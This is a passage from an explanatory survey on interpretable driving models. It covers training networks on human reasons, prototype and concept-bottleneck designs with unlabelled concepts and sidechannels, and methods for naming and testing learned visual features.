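In language models, too, it is unclear how much of the benefit of explanations comes from their content. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a model to rate conversations, with or without written explanations of the ratings. Explanations helped in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating task. For ratings of how natural a conversation sounded, they also tried replacing the explanations with random words taken from them. On 500 conversations rated by experts, the squared error was 0.0175 without explanations, 0.0118 with the random words and 0.0117 with the real text. On a set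 of chatbot conversations, the figures were 0.0184, 0.0170 and 0.0126, so the content accounted for most of the gain there.

The order of answer and explanation matters too. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) describes small language models that learned from explanations written by a larger one. Shuffling the words of these explanations made almost no difference to accuracy when they came after the answer, but lowered it sharply when they came before. With shuffled explanations, Gemma-2B scored 71.13 on one test if they followed the answer and 25.80 if they preceded it. So an explanation that comes first can affect the answer, at least by disrupting it, while one that comes afterwards may improve training even if it makes no sense.

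### What joint training can claim

Training on reasons does change the features a model learns. In the toy example, the reason head needs a feature for red lamps, which a network trained only on actions might never learn. Once the shared layers contain this feature, the action head can use it too. If the developers later add more examples of red lights without waiting cars, the action head only has to give the existing feature more weight.

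Explanations can also act as a regulariser, and Xu and colleagues attributed their model's large gains on turns to this effect. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the models trained without explanations often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while the error of those trained with explanations stayed stable.

The benefit can be large when there is little data. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that with 50 training images, explanations raised accuracy on a fox-versus-cat task from 0.594 to 0.750. Results also became much more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 0.119 to 0.029. In a bird task with 30 images, accuracy rose from 0.627 to 0.777. Gains like these can justify collecting human reasons even for a system that never displays any, and Shah and colleagues recommend considering explanations in training for this reason.

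## Can unlabelled visual concepts be joined to human reasons?

A driving model may base its decisions on features that nobody named, and a reason head trained on a fixed list cannot output them. In 2022, two teams tried to include such features in the explanation. Jing and colleagues' model, InAction, compares parts of the image with visual patterns it learned without labels. It also predicts the human reasons, and uses both the comparisons and the predicted reasons to choose an action. Sawada and Nakamura put labelled and unlabelled concepts in one layer. In both models, information from the image can still affect the action without passing through a named reason.

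### How InAction learns visual patterns

InAction uses the same kind of object detector as Xu and colleagues' network. It turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and describes each patch with 128 numbers between 0 and 1. The model also learns prototypes, each a list of 128 numbers, and compares them with every patch to detect particular visual patterns. Each action has six prototypes, so the four actions in BDD-OIA have 24 in total.

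The similarity between a patch and a prototype is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

Here d² is the squared distance, which one gets by squaring the difference between each pair of numbers and adding up the 128 results. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, the score behaves like this:

| Difference in each of the 128 numbers | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
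| 0 | 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.03 |

Only a very close match gets a high score. Comparing one prototype with all 49 patches gives a 7 × 7 map of where its pattern appears. Earlier prototype models, which recognised objects, kept only the highest score in each map. Jing and colleagues keep the whole map because a car straight ahead requires a different action from a car in the next lane.

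A separate loss shapes the prototypes. For each image, it equals 0.1 times the smallest d² between any patch and any prototype of the correct action, minus 0.01 times the smallest d² between any patch and any prototype of another action. If a "stop" image's smallest d² is 0.5 to a "stop" prototype and 2 to a prototype of another action, the loss is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.03. Training lowers the loss by pulling patches towards prototypes of the correct action and pushing them away from the others.

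This loss needs only one matching patch per image and does not use the human reasons. A "stop" prototype can therefore represent anything that often appears in "stop" images, such as a red lamp or a row of brake lights. People have to work out afterwards what it represents by looking at the patches it matches best.

### Where the human reasons come in

InAction next selects the ten patches closest to any prototype. It attaches the average of all 49 patches, which describes the whole scene, to each one. Two heads use these features, one to predict the human reasons and the other to predict the action. This part resembles Xu and colleagues' network, except that the selected patches need not contain anything the object detector recognises.

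A further layer predicts the action again, this time from the 24 prototype maps and the 21 predicted reasons. It only multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, so anyone can check each input's contribution. In one scene where the car could go forward or turn left, the totals were 3.750 for "forward" and 1.351 for "turn left", which correspond to probabilities of 0.977 and 0.794. A prototype that matched red traffic lights counted against "forward" wherever it appeared near the top of the image, but against "turn left" only in the top left corner.

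InAction then adds the two action predictions together. For a video, it repeats the whole process for every frame and combines the results, giving more weight to the frames it has learned to treat as important.

### Two paths to one action

The visual path is the action head, which works directly from visual features. The explanation path is the layer that combines maps and reasons. The decision is the sum of the two paths' outputs.

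The visual path does not use the similarity scores or the predicted reasons in its calculation, although the prototypes help choose its ten patches. Suppose the car approaches a red light behind a queue. The explanation path gives "stop" a total of −1, while the visual path gives it +2 because of the brake lights. The sum is +1, which gives a probability of 0.73, so the car stops. The display could show "the traffic light is red" and a map highlighting the lamp, even though the similarity scores and predicted reasons together counted against stopping.

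On the explanation path, the prototype maps supply 24 × 7 × 7 = 1,176 inputs and the human reasons supply 21, or 1.8 per cent of the total. A few inputs can matter a lot if their weights are large, but nothing in the training requires large weights. As in Xu and colleagues' network, no term in the loss compares actions with reasons. If the maps suffice to predict the action, the layer's weights on all 21 reasons can be near zero without increasing the loss.

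Jing and colleagues compared the two paths on BDD-OIA and found that each did better than the other on some actions, while their sum did best. They take this as evidence that the paths complement each other, which seems fair. But it also means that the path that bypasses both explanations is more accurate for some actions.

### Results on BDD-OIA

For comparison, Jing and colleagues retrained Xu and colleagues' model from its published code. The table gives F1 scores, first over all predictions and then averaged over the labels.

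| Model | Actions, all | Actions, average | Reasons, all | Reasons, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, as first reported | 0.734 | 0.718 | 0.422 | 0.208 |
| The same model, retrained | 0.705 | 0.689 | 0.501 | 0.293 |
| InAction, using detected objects | 0.706 | 0.687 | 0.558 | 0.332 |
| InAction, using image patches | 0.714 | 0.694 | 0.565 | 0.347 |

InAction scored 0.064 higher on reasons than the retrained version of Xu and colleagues' model, but only 0.009 higher on actions. Its action score is lower than the one Xu and colleagues first reported. The two versions of their model differ by 0.029 on actions, about three times InAction's gain, so it is hard to say whether the prototypes improved the decisions at all. The retrained model also gave better reasons but worse actions than the original, which had the same design, so the two scores can evidently move in opposite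 directions.

Jing and colleagues also give examples in which they think the prototypes made up for missing labels. In one scene, a vehicle was close by in the left lane, but the annotators had not marked it and had labelled a left turn as allowed. InAction predicted only "forward", which counts as a mistake under the labels, though a careful driver might agree with the prediction. A prototype that matches vehicles on the left may have prevented the left-turn prediction, but the visual path could also have done so.

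### Free-text reasons in the PSI dataset

The other test used PSI (for "pedestrian situated intent"), a set of real encounters between cars and pedestrians. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how 110 drivers recorded the road ahead for a year, capturing more than 70,000 encounters with pedestrians. In over 3,000 of these, the car and the pedestrian would have collided if both had kept their speed and direction. The dataset now holds 196 such encounters, each lasting 15 seconds. InAction used an earlier version with 110 encounters.

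Between 9 and 24 licensed drivers watched each video. They judged whether the pedestrian meant to cross, said what they would do as the driver, and explained both in their own words. In more than 30 per cent of the encounters, fewer than half the drivers agreed on any one judgement about the pedestrian at some point. Researchers still use the explanations. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026), for example, describes a model whose inputs include cues taken from them, such as gaze direction and hesitation.

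A reason head needs a fixed list of reasons, so Jing and colleagues made one from the free text. They used grammatical rules to split the sentences into fragments, and BERT, a language model, to turn each fragment into a list of numbers. They then grouped fragments with similar numbers into 29 clusters and treated each cluster as one reason.

Nobody defined these 29 reasons in advance, and some seem to include the decision itself. One recurring explanation in the examples begins "I would reduce speed and be prepared to stop", so a model that outputs it along with "slow down" has largely repeated its action. During training, such labels also give the network extra information about the correct action, apart from any information about its causes.

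The model had to choose between "maintain speed", "slow down" and "stop". InAction's accuracy was 0.734, compared with 0.643 for Xu and colleagues' model, and its average over the three actions was 0.722, compared with 0.593. These gains are far larger than on BDD-OIA. Little of the improvement came from using video, since InAction still reached 0.719 with only the last frame. The F1 score for reasons rose from 0.189 to 0.285, but agreement with the annotators remained low.

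### What did the prototypes learn unaided?

Jing and colleagues also trained versions of InAction with parts removed, which is called an ablation. The table shows the main results on PSI.

| Version | Accuracy | Average over the three actions | Reason F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 0.510 | 0.333 | – |
| Prototypes and human reasons | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.232 |
| Visual path and human reasons | 0.708 | 0.652 | 0.240 |
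| Full model without the prototype loss | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.244 |
| Full model | 0.734 | 0.722 | 0.285 |

The first row shows what a model would score if it always output "maintain speed". It would be right about every example with that label and wrong about all the others, so its average over the three actions would be (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.333. Its overall accuracy would be the share of examples labelled "maintain speed", which is 5,800 of 11,902, or 0.487, in the whole dataset and could easily be 0.510 in the test set. The prototypes alone had almost certainly learned nothing that helped to tell the three actions apart.

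One possible cause is the prototype loss, which weights pulling a patch towards its own action's prototypes ten times as heavily as pushing it away from other actions' prototypes. A prototype that matched plain road surface would satisfy the pull on nearly every image without distinguishing any action. The training may also have failed for a more ordinary reason, such as a badly chosen learning rate. Jing and colleagues report one result for this version and do not investigate it.

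Adding human reasons raised accuracy to 0.693 and the average to 0.688. Jing and colleagues see this as proof that the human labels contribute, and the size of the increase supports their view. The result fits less well with the idea that prototypes fill the gaps in a human list, because the prototypes became useful only once the model had the list.

The jump has two possible explanations. Training on reasons may have changed the patch features so that the prototypes came to match things like pedestrians and traffic lights. Or the model may have predicted the action from features used to predict the reasons, while the prototypes remained as uninformative as before. The ablation table can't show which happened because each row comes from a separately trained network. One could find out by replacing the trained model's prototype maps with their average values and checking how many decisions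 change.

The prototypes seem to improve the full model. Its accuracy is 0.026 higher and its average over the actions is 0.070 higher than in the version with only the visual path and human reasons. But only 22 of the 110 videos were used for testing, and the examples cut from them overlap by 80 per cent, so a few videos could account for the difference in accuracy.

Jing and colleagues show that a model trained with all these parts scores well, but not which parts produce its decisions. They did not test the full model by intervention, for example by overwriting a predicted reason or blanking out a prototype map and checking whether the action changed.

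### Labelled and unlabelled concepts in one layer

Sawada and Nakamura began with a concept bottleneck, a design in which the decision depends on the image only through named concepts. Such a model can't be very accurate if the list of concepts is too short, so they added unlabelled concepts to the same layer as the named ones. They compared these to the know-how that people use but can't put into words. For BDD-OIA, the layer has 30 concepts: the 21 human reasons and nine unlabelled ones. For each image, the model sets the two smallest of the nine to zero, which is meant to make the rest easier to interpret.

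They first tested the model on the same bird photographs that Hendricks and colleagues used. With 112 labelled concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, the error in naming the species was 0.199. Adding 144 unlabelled concepts lowered it to 0.177, and adding just 16 lowered it to 0.183. The error on the labelled concepts also fell slightly, from 0.031 to 0.028.

In another experiment, Sawada and Nakamura kept the total number of concepts at 112 and replaced more and more of the labelled ones with unlabelled ones. The error in naming the species hardly changed, while an ordinary bottleneck that lost the same labelled concepts got much worse. If the unlabelled concepts had relearned the missing human ones, the layer as a whole would have stayed closely correlated with the human labels. It did not, and they conclude that the two kinds of concept have little in common. Since the model can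 name birds about equally well with few human concepts or many, you can't tell much from its accuracy about whether it uses the named ones.

On BDD-OIA, adding unlabelled concepts raised the overall F1 score from 0.661 to 0.704 for actions and from 0.412 to 0.522 for reasons. Turns improved the most, from 0.431 to 0.525 in one direction and from 0.483 to 0.551 in the other. A version with only unlabelled concepts scored 0.612 on actions. Xu and colleagues' model, as first reported, scored higher on actions but lower on reasons than the model with both kinds of concepts. Sawada and Nakamura warn against comparing the two models' scores directly, because the models calculate different things.

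Unlabelled concepts can predict actions well without any human reasons, so the failure of InAction's prototypes on PSI seems less likely to be a general rule. *C-SENN* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) trained a model on BDD-OIA with action labels only. To encourage the model to learn distinct concepts around objects, it penalised overlap between concepts and also used training copies of the images in which noise replaced everything but the detected objects. The model's mean F1 over the four actions was 0.618, slightly better than the 0.610 of a bottleneck trained on all 21 human reasons.

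But the concepts it learned correlated only weakly with those reasons. One responded to the right-hand side of objects and another to the foot of each object, and neither is on the human list. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such concepts might offer new insights, but a passenger would probably find them hard to understand.

### Weights that depend on the image

An ordinary bottleneck multiplies each concept by a fixed weight. In Sawada and Nakamura's model, the weights are themselves computed from the image. The score for an action is

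f(*x*) = θ₁(*x*)c₁(*x*) + θ₂(*x*)c₂(*x*) + … + θ₃₀(*x*)c₃₀(*x*),

where c₁(*x*) is the value of the first concept in image *x* and θ₁(*x*) is its weight for that image.

This formula comes from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). A self-explaining network outputs a small set of concepts and a weight for each, and these pairs are its explanation. A weighted sum is easy to read, and letting the weights vary with the input makes it much more powerful. For example, "obstacle: car" can have a large weight on one street and a weight near zero on another.

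Weights that vary with the input can also carry information that no concept represents. Suppose two scenes show a red light, and the concept "the traffic light is red" has the value 0.9 in both. In the first, cars are queuing with their brake lights on, and the network gives the concept a weight of +2 for "stop". The score is 1.8, which gives a probability of 0.86, so the car stops. In the second, the road is empty and the weight is −2, so the score is −1.8, the probability of stopping is 0.14, and the car drives on. The explanation for the first scene, a red light with a large positive weight, looks perfect but omits the brake lights, which determined the weight.

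Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge the danger. Without further constraints, they write, such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network. They therefore add a penalty for unstable weights. When the image changes slightly, the score can change because the concepts change or because the weights do:

change in f = Σ θᵢ × (change in cᵢ) + Σ cᵢ × (change in θᵢ).

The penalty measures how much the actual change in f differs from the first sum, so it is small only when the second sum is small. The weights then barely change, and the model behaves like an ordinary weighted sum near that image.

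This protects against sudden jumps, but probably not against the brake-light problem. Training applies the penalty at individual images, and an image of an empty road is far from one of a queue of cars, so the weights can be almost constant around each scene and still have opposite signs in the two. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola intend the model to be simple only locally, because a single set of weights for all images would make it less powerful.

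The network sizes suggest that much of the computation goes into producing the weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say they rely mainly on the weights for the model's capacity. In Sawada and Nakamura's model, one layer computes the concepts from the shared image features, while three layers compute the weights. Their stability penalty counts for only a thousandth or a hundredth as much as the loss on the actions.

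### How much do models use a path around the concepts?

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use the term sidechannel for anything that carries information from the image to the decision outside the labelled concepts. They count both the unlabelled concepts and the image-dependent weights in Sawada and Nakamura's model as sidechannels. Image-dependent weights therefore reopen a path around the concepts, but a measurement is needed to show whether a trained model relies on it.

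Debot and Marra propose a simple measure. They replace the sidechannel's output with a value that is the same for every image and count how often the decision stays the same. If it stays the same for 600 of 1,000 images, the score is 60 per cent, and the other 400 decisions depended on the sidechannel. They tested five designs on photographs of faces and on pairs of handwritten digits to be added together. Models trained only for accuracy got low scores, even on the digit task with designs that could have solved it from the labelled concepts alone.

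They did not test Sawada and Nakamura's model, but they give a reason to expect it to rely heavily on its sidechannel. Fixed weights can only add concepts up. If the right action depends on how concepts combine, the variable weights or the unlabelled concepts have to represent the combination, even when the list of named concepts is complete. One could test InAction in much the same way, by holding its visual path and prototype maps at average values and counting how many decisions stay the same.

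A sidechannel isn't necessarily a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model restricted to them must either lose accuracy or get the missing information some other way. On this view, a model should be judged by whether its decisions improve when someone corrects a wrong concept. Debot and Marra object that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its sidechannel. Responding well to corrections may be enough for someone who wants to improve the car's decisions, but it doesn't show what else contributed to them.

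When a user corrects a labelled concept, the sidechannel usually keeps its old value, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes of its own design. If the user changes "the traffic light is red" from no to yes, the unlabelled features in the sidechannel may still indicate a green light and outweigh the correction. The paper's design limits this problem by randomly switching off the whole sidechannel during training, so that the model learns to rely on the labelled concepts where it can.

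Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, connect the two kinds of concept instead. Their model learns how labelled and unlabelled concepts vary together, and uses this to update the unlabelled ones after a correction. With one concept of each kind, the rule is

new unlabelled value = old unlabelled value + (covariance / variance) × (corrected value − predicted value),

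where the covariance measures how strongly the two vary together and the variance is that of the labelled concept. If the ratio is 0.6 and a user raises the labelled value by 4, the unlabelled value rises by 2.4. They tested the model on photographs of birds and other animals, after cutting the lists of concepts from 112 to 22 and from 85 to 9. It was more accurate than the models they compared it with, and corrections still improved its decisions.

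The update follows which concepts tend to occur together in the training data, and those patterns may not fit the scene in front of the car. Suppose an unlabelled concept stands for brake lights, and a user corrects the traffic light to red on an empty road. The model would then also raise the value for brake lights, although there are none. The car might now stop correctly, but partly for a false reason.

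## How can we tell what an unlabelled concept stands for?

A passenger can't understand InAction's prototypes until someone describes what they detect. If the description is wrong, the explanation will mislead even when it points to the right prototype. Researchers name a feature by comparing it with things people already understand, such as images, labels and words.

### Looking at the best matches

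The simplest method is to run many images through the network and look at the patches where the feature is most active, but this can easily give the feature the wrong name.

Suppose a prototype matches red traffic lights with a similarity of about 4 and brake lights with about 2. It is active in 100 of 1,000 street images, of which 40 contain a red traffic light and 60 contain only brake lights. The ten patches with the highest similarity all show traffic lights, so a researcher names the prototype "red traffic light", although most of the images that activate it don't contain one.

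The weaker matches may matter more to the decision. Suppose InAction's weight for "stop" is 0.5 at every position in the image. One traffic light with a match score of 4 adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the "stop" score, while brake lights in three patches, each with a match score of 2, add 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. The prototype would then add more to the "stop" score in queues than at traffic lights, even though none of its ten best patches shows a queue.

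Real networks have units with more than one meaning. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows one whose 50 strongest responses include people in some images and a bracket in others. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating such meanings, notes that a longer list of top responses may capture more of them.

But it is hard to choose how strongly an image must activate a concept to count as an example of it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that many of the images above a threshold will lie just above it, so a slightly different threshold can give a different set of examples. In their simulation, a small change in the target activation shifted 1.7 to 3.5 per cent of the selected distribution, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 per cent for a method without a sharp cutoff. These shifts are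 small, and the simulation did not use a real vision model.

### Starting from a label

Researchers can also start with a name and look for a matching feature. To train a linear probe for "red traffic light", they collect images with and without one, record the activations in one layer of the network, and fit a simple classifier that tells the two groups apart. The classifier's weights define a direction in that layer, called a concept activation vector. They can then move an image's activations slightly in that direction and measure whether "stop" becomes more likely.

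A successful probe shows that the layer contains information about the label. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts* that the probe may have found only a correlation that the network doesn't use. In city images, a probe for red traffic lights could learn to detect brake lights instead. If moving the activations along the probe's direction then made the car stop, it could be because the network was responding to brake lights. Adding images of queues at green lights to the examples without red traffic lights would make this mistake less likely.

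Network Dissection, an older method that Lee and colleagues describe, compares the region where a unit is active with outlines that people have drawn around objects and parts. It measures how well they match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. It can only return names for things that people have outlined.

### Matching features to words

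CLIP is a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. CLIP-Dissect uses it to compare the images that activate a unit most with the 20,000 most common English words, and picks the closest word. This needs no labelled images, but it relies on those images, so it would probably also label the prototype above "traffic light". It returns a word even when none of them fits.

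*Sparse CLIP* (2026) applies the idea to a version of CLIP whose own features respond to both images and words. It names each feature after the words that activate it most, chosen from 98,619 candidates. The images and words that most activate a feature usually agree, but they can differ in kind. For a feature named "British", the images show currency, buildings and food, while the words are mostly names of cities.

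### Splitting features into sparse parts

If one unit has several meanings, it may help to split it up before naming it. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations *z* and computes

f(*z*) = TopK(*z*W₁ + b₁),

where W₁ and b₁ are learned numbers and TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. A second step reconstructs *z* as f(*z*)W₂ + b₂, and training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Since only a few of the new features can be active at once, each tends to specialise.

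An image encoder's activations can be split into thousands of features, so researchers often have a vision-language model name them. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) splits the activations of two encoders into 8,192 features each. In one method, the researchers show the language model the five images that activate a feature most and ask what the images have in common. In another, called steering, they give the model a blank white image, add the feature to the encoder's activations and ask the model what it sees.

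The names based on top images often showed what Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias. For one feature, the top images led to the name "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. The feature seems to have responded to the branches rather than the birds that appeared with them. In the same way, a feature for the poles that hold traffic lights could get the name "traffic light".

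They examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in matching the active region. For the InternVL3 encoder, the method based on top images gave 125 of these an animal name when heat maps marked the active region, but only 19 when everything outside that region was hidden. Steering gave none of them an animal name. The error is probably much rarer among all features, because these 300 were chosen for the methods' disagreement.

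### Choosing a sentence as the reason

A driving model can choose from another model's written descriptions of the scene instead of naming features. In *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4V to list the objects in an image, identify which mattered most for driving, and describe their details. Their network then scores each description for each action and displays the one that contributes most. For a car that stops, this might be "pedestrian crossing from left to right in front of the car".

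The network has a visual branch and a text branch, and computes

score for an action = 0.8 × visual score + 0.2 × text score.

If the visual branch gives "stop" a score of 3 and the best sentence gives it 1, the weighted total is 2.4 + 0.2 = 2.6. The displayed sentence contributes more than any other sentence, but only about 8 per cent of the total.

Even that share may not come from what the sentence describes. The text branch uses each sentence to select features from the whole scene, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the branch's output comes mainly from those features. The sentence about the pedestrian could therefore score highly because of brake lights elsewhere in the image. If GPT-4V never mentioned the brake lights, the network could not display them as a reason.

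To make better use of the text, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the correct action for each training image and had it pick the related sentences. They then trained an extra module to prefer those sentences. In this form of explanation supervision, a language model replaces human annotators, so the method favours sentences that seem to fit the action.

The design improves decisions. On BDD-OIA, the average F1 score over the four actions was 0.726 with the visual branch alone, 0.711 with the text branch alone, 0.732 with both, and 0.748 with the extra module. Adding the text branch to the visual one raised the score by only 0.006, which suggests that the visual branch could make most of the decisions without any sentence.

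### Why human words fit badly

Unlabelled concepts would be easier to name if networks divided the world up as people do. The reasons people list are a poor guide even to what people see on the road. Hu and colleagues point out that one BDD-OIA image is labelled "traffic light is green" although no traffic light is visible. Its labels also give no reason for stopping or for not turning left. The researchers criticise "follow traffic" as unhelpful on a congested street, and "traffic light" as too vague on its own.

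People also choose different words for the same thing. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to find its own concepts in bird photographs, then asked 30 people per concept to pick phrases that described the highlighted regions. People found something consistent to describe 87.4 per cent of the time, but only 53.0 per cent of pairs of answers matched exactly. Even for regions that the researchers had marked by hand, only 59.5 per cent matched, so much of the disagreement comes from the people and the list of phrases rather than from strange concepts.

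A name can also be too coarse, as Jing and colleagues noted about the label "obstacles on the right lane". A network may have separate features for near and distant vans, because only a near one rules out a lane change. Giving both features the same name would hide that difference.

Other features are broader than any common word. In a test with simple shapes, Wang and colleagues found that one learned concept often covered several shapes. Lee and colleagues describe a method that names units by combining words into logical expressions, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which match the active regions better than single words do. "Red traffic light OR brake light" would be a more accurate name for the prototype above, but a passenger would still not know which of the two made the car stop.

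### Concept frustration

A missing concept can also change how the named concepts relate to each other. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows two concepts, the distance to the North Pole and the distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But if the traveller goes underground, both poles get closer, which makes no sense without a concept of depth.

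To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues represent labelled and unlabelled concepts as directions in a network's activations. They measure the similarity between each pair of directions on a scale from −1 to 1. Two labelled concepts and an unlabelled one are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂),

where Z is the similarity between the labelled concepts and S₁ and S₂ are their similarities to the unlabelled one. Suppose Z = −0.4, S₁ = 0.6 and S₂ = 0.5. The labelled concepts oppose each other, yet both agree with the unlabelled one. The product S₁ × S₂ is 0.30, and this is the triple's frustration score. For each labelled pair, they use the unlabelled concept with the highest score.

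Similarity here depends on the task. Parisini and colleagues train a separate classifier on the activations and use the Fisher information, which measures how strongly its output reacts to small changes. Before scaling, the similarity of directions *q* and *d* is the average of

p(1 − p)(g·*q*)(g·*d*),

where p is the probability of one answer, g is the direction that raises its score fastest, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The average covers examples with p between 0.2 and 0.8, where the classifier is unsure. Two directions count as similar if moving along either tends to push the answer the same way.

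For example, let g = (2, 0), *q* = (1, 3) and *d* = (1, −3). The ordinary dot product *q*·*d* is 1 − 9 = −8, so the directions look opposed. But g·*q* and g·*d* are both 2, so both directions have the same effect on the answer. If g were the same for every example, no triple could be frustrated, because the signs would always agree. The score therefore depends on the concepts affecting the answer differently in different examples.

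In 50 simulations of the traveller's world, the average frustration score was 0.126 on a flat Earth and 0.198 on a round one. Ordinary similarity did not distinguish the two. Parisini and colleagues then generated 600 datasets in which hidden concepts were independent of the known ones, or either reinforced or contradicted the relations between them.

| Average | Independent | Reinforcing | Contradicting |
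|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy using known concepts only | 0.783 | 0.718 | 0.699 |
| Accuracy of an unrestricted classifier | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Frustration score | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.037 |

Contradictions lowered the accuracy of models limited to the known concepts without making the task harder for an unrestricted classifier. But most of this drop also occurred when the hidden concepts reinforced the known relations. The frustration score rose there too, so a higher score does not prove a contradiction.

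They also tested photographs of gulls and terns. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing one was a solid wing pattern. Adding it lowered the frustration score from 0.068 to 0.006 and raised accuracy from 0.639 to 0.755. For detecting sarcastic headlines, adding the intensity of the sentiment lowered the score from 0.045 to 0.005 and raised accuracy from 0.728 to 0.805. Both drops in the score were barely statistically significant (p = 0.049 for each), and the gains in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.097 and 0.058).

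In both tasks, the researchers already knew the missing concept and had chosen it because it formed a frustrated triple. The experiments suggest that the score can help show that a list of concepts is incomplete, but they don't show that someone could use it to find an unknown concept and name it correctly.

### What a good name would have to predict

A name is useful if people can use it to predict when the feature will and won't be active on images they haven't seen. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates both requirements with a unit that responds to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

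| Name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of images fitting the name that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here IoU counts images instead of areas. Asking people whether a name fits the top images measures only the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by removing correct labels or adding extra ones, either of which should lower the score. Only five, including IoU and F1, passed both tests.

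Suppose the prototype activates on 100 of the 1,000 street images. A red traffic light appears in 50 images, and 40 of these activate the prototype, so the name "red traffic light" has an IoU of 40/(100 + 50 − 40) = 0.36, although it fits all ten of the best patches. A red traffic light or brake lights appear in 120 images, including all 100 that activate the prototype, so the broader name "red traffic light or brake lights" has an IoU of 100/120 = 0.83.

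Ferrando and colleagues tested automatic names by generating new images from them. They measured how often a feature was more active on an image generated from its name than on a random photograph, where 50 per cent would be chance. With heat maps on the top images, the results were:

| Naming method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 67.5% | 65.5% |
| Top images | 79.1% | 77.5% |
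| Top images and steering together | 83.8% | 83.3% |

The names clearly carry information, but this test is easy to pass. The prototype for red lamps would probably pass even if it were named "red traffic light", because few random photographs contain brake lights. The measure, AUROC, is also not among the five that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests.

The names were much worse at predicting where in an image a feature would be active. Ferrando and colleagues took new images that strongly activated each feature, had a separate program mark the region that the feature's name described, and compared that region with the active one. The average IoU was between 0.20 and 0.23 for every method. Two regions of equal size with an IoU of 0.20 share only a third of their area. Some of the mismatch may come from the program that marked the regions.

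People can tell fairly well what a concept stands for without having a name for it. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed participants a feature's top images with heat maps, then asked them to click where it would be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the six vision models scored between 71 and 86. The task did not test whether participants could tell when a feature would be inactive.

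Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they understood a feature. When they described features in words, they were most confident about those of a model called DINOv2 but agreed with each other least about them. Colin and colleagues also found that an older test, in which people choose which of two images activates a feature, can make people seem to understand more than they do. For one model, participants chose correctly 60 per cent of the time even when the example images revealed almost nothing about the feature.

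A test of whether a feature in a driving model stands for "red traffic light" should include similar images without one. If the name is right, the feature should be active for red traffic lights near and far, by day and by night, but not for brake lights, red shop signs or a traffic light edited from red to green in an otherwise identical image.

### A correct name does not show that the decision uses the feature

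The prototype could pass all these tests and still have a weight of zero for every action. Its name would be correct, but "the traffic light is red" would be an unfaithful reason for stopping. To find out whether the decision uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, raising or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept. For example, Lee and colleagues describe an image generator that produced fewer trees when researchers removed the units for trees.

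Steering is also an intervention, but Ferrando and colleagues looked at its effect on image descriptions. Their work shows that a feature can affect what the language model writes. A separate test would be needed to show that a feature affects a driving model's actions.

Intervening on a feature can't by itself show that its name is right either. If someone switches off the prototype that responds to both red traffic lights and brake lights, the car may no longer brake at red lights, as we would expect if the prototype stood only for red traffic lights. Testing the name "red traffic light" also requires switching the prototype off while the car is queuing at a green light. If the car then drives towards the vehicle in front, the prototype was also helping it respond to brake lights, and the name is too narrow.

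## Can correct decisions rest on concepts that mean the wrong thing?

InAction's prototypes have no names until someone studies them. In other models, developers first write traffic rules using words such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a network then has to learn from images with labelled actions what each word refers to.

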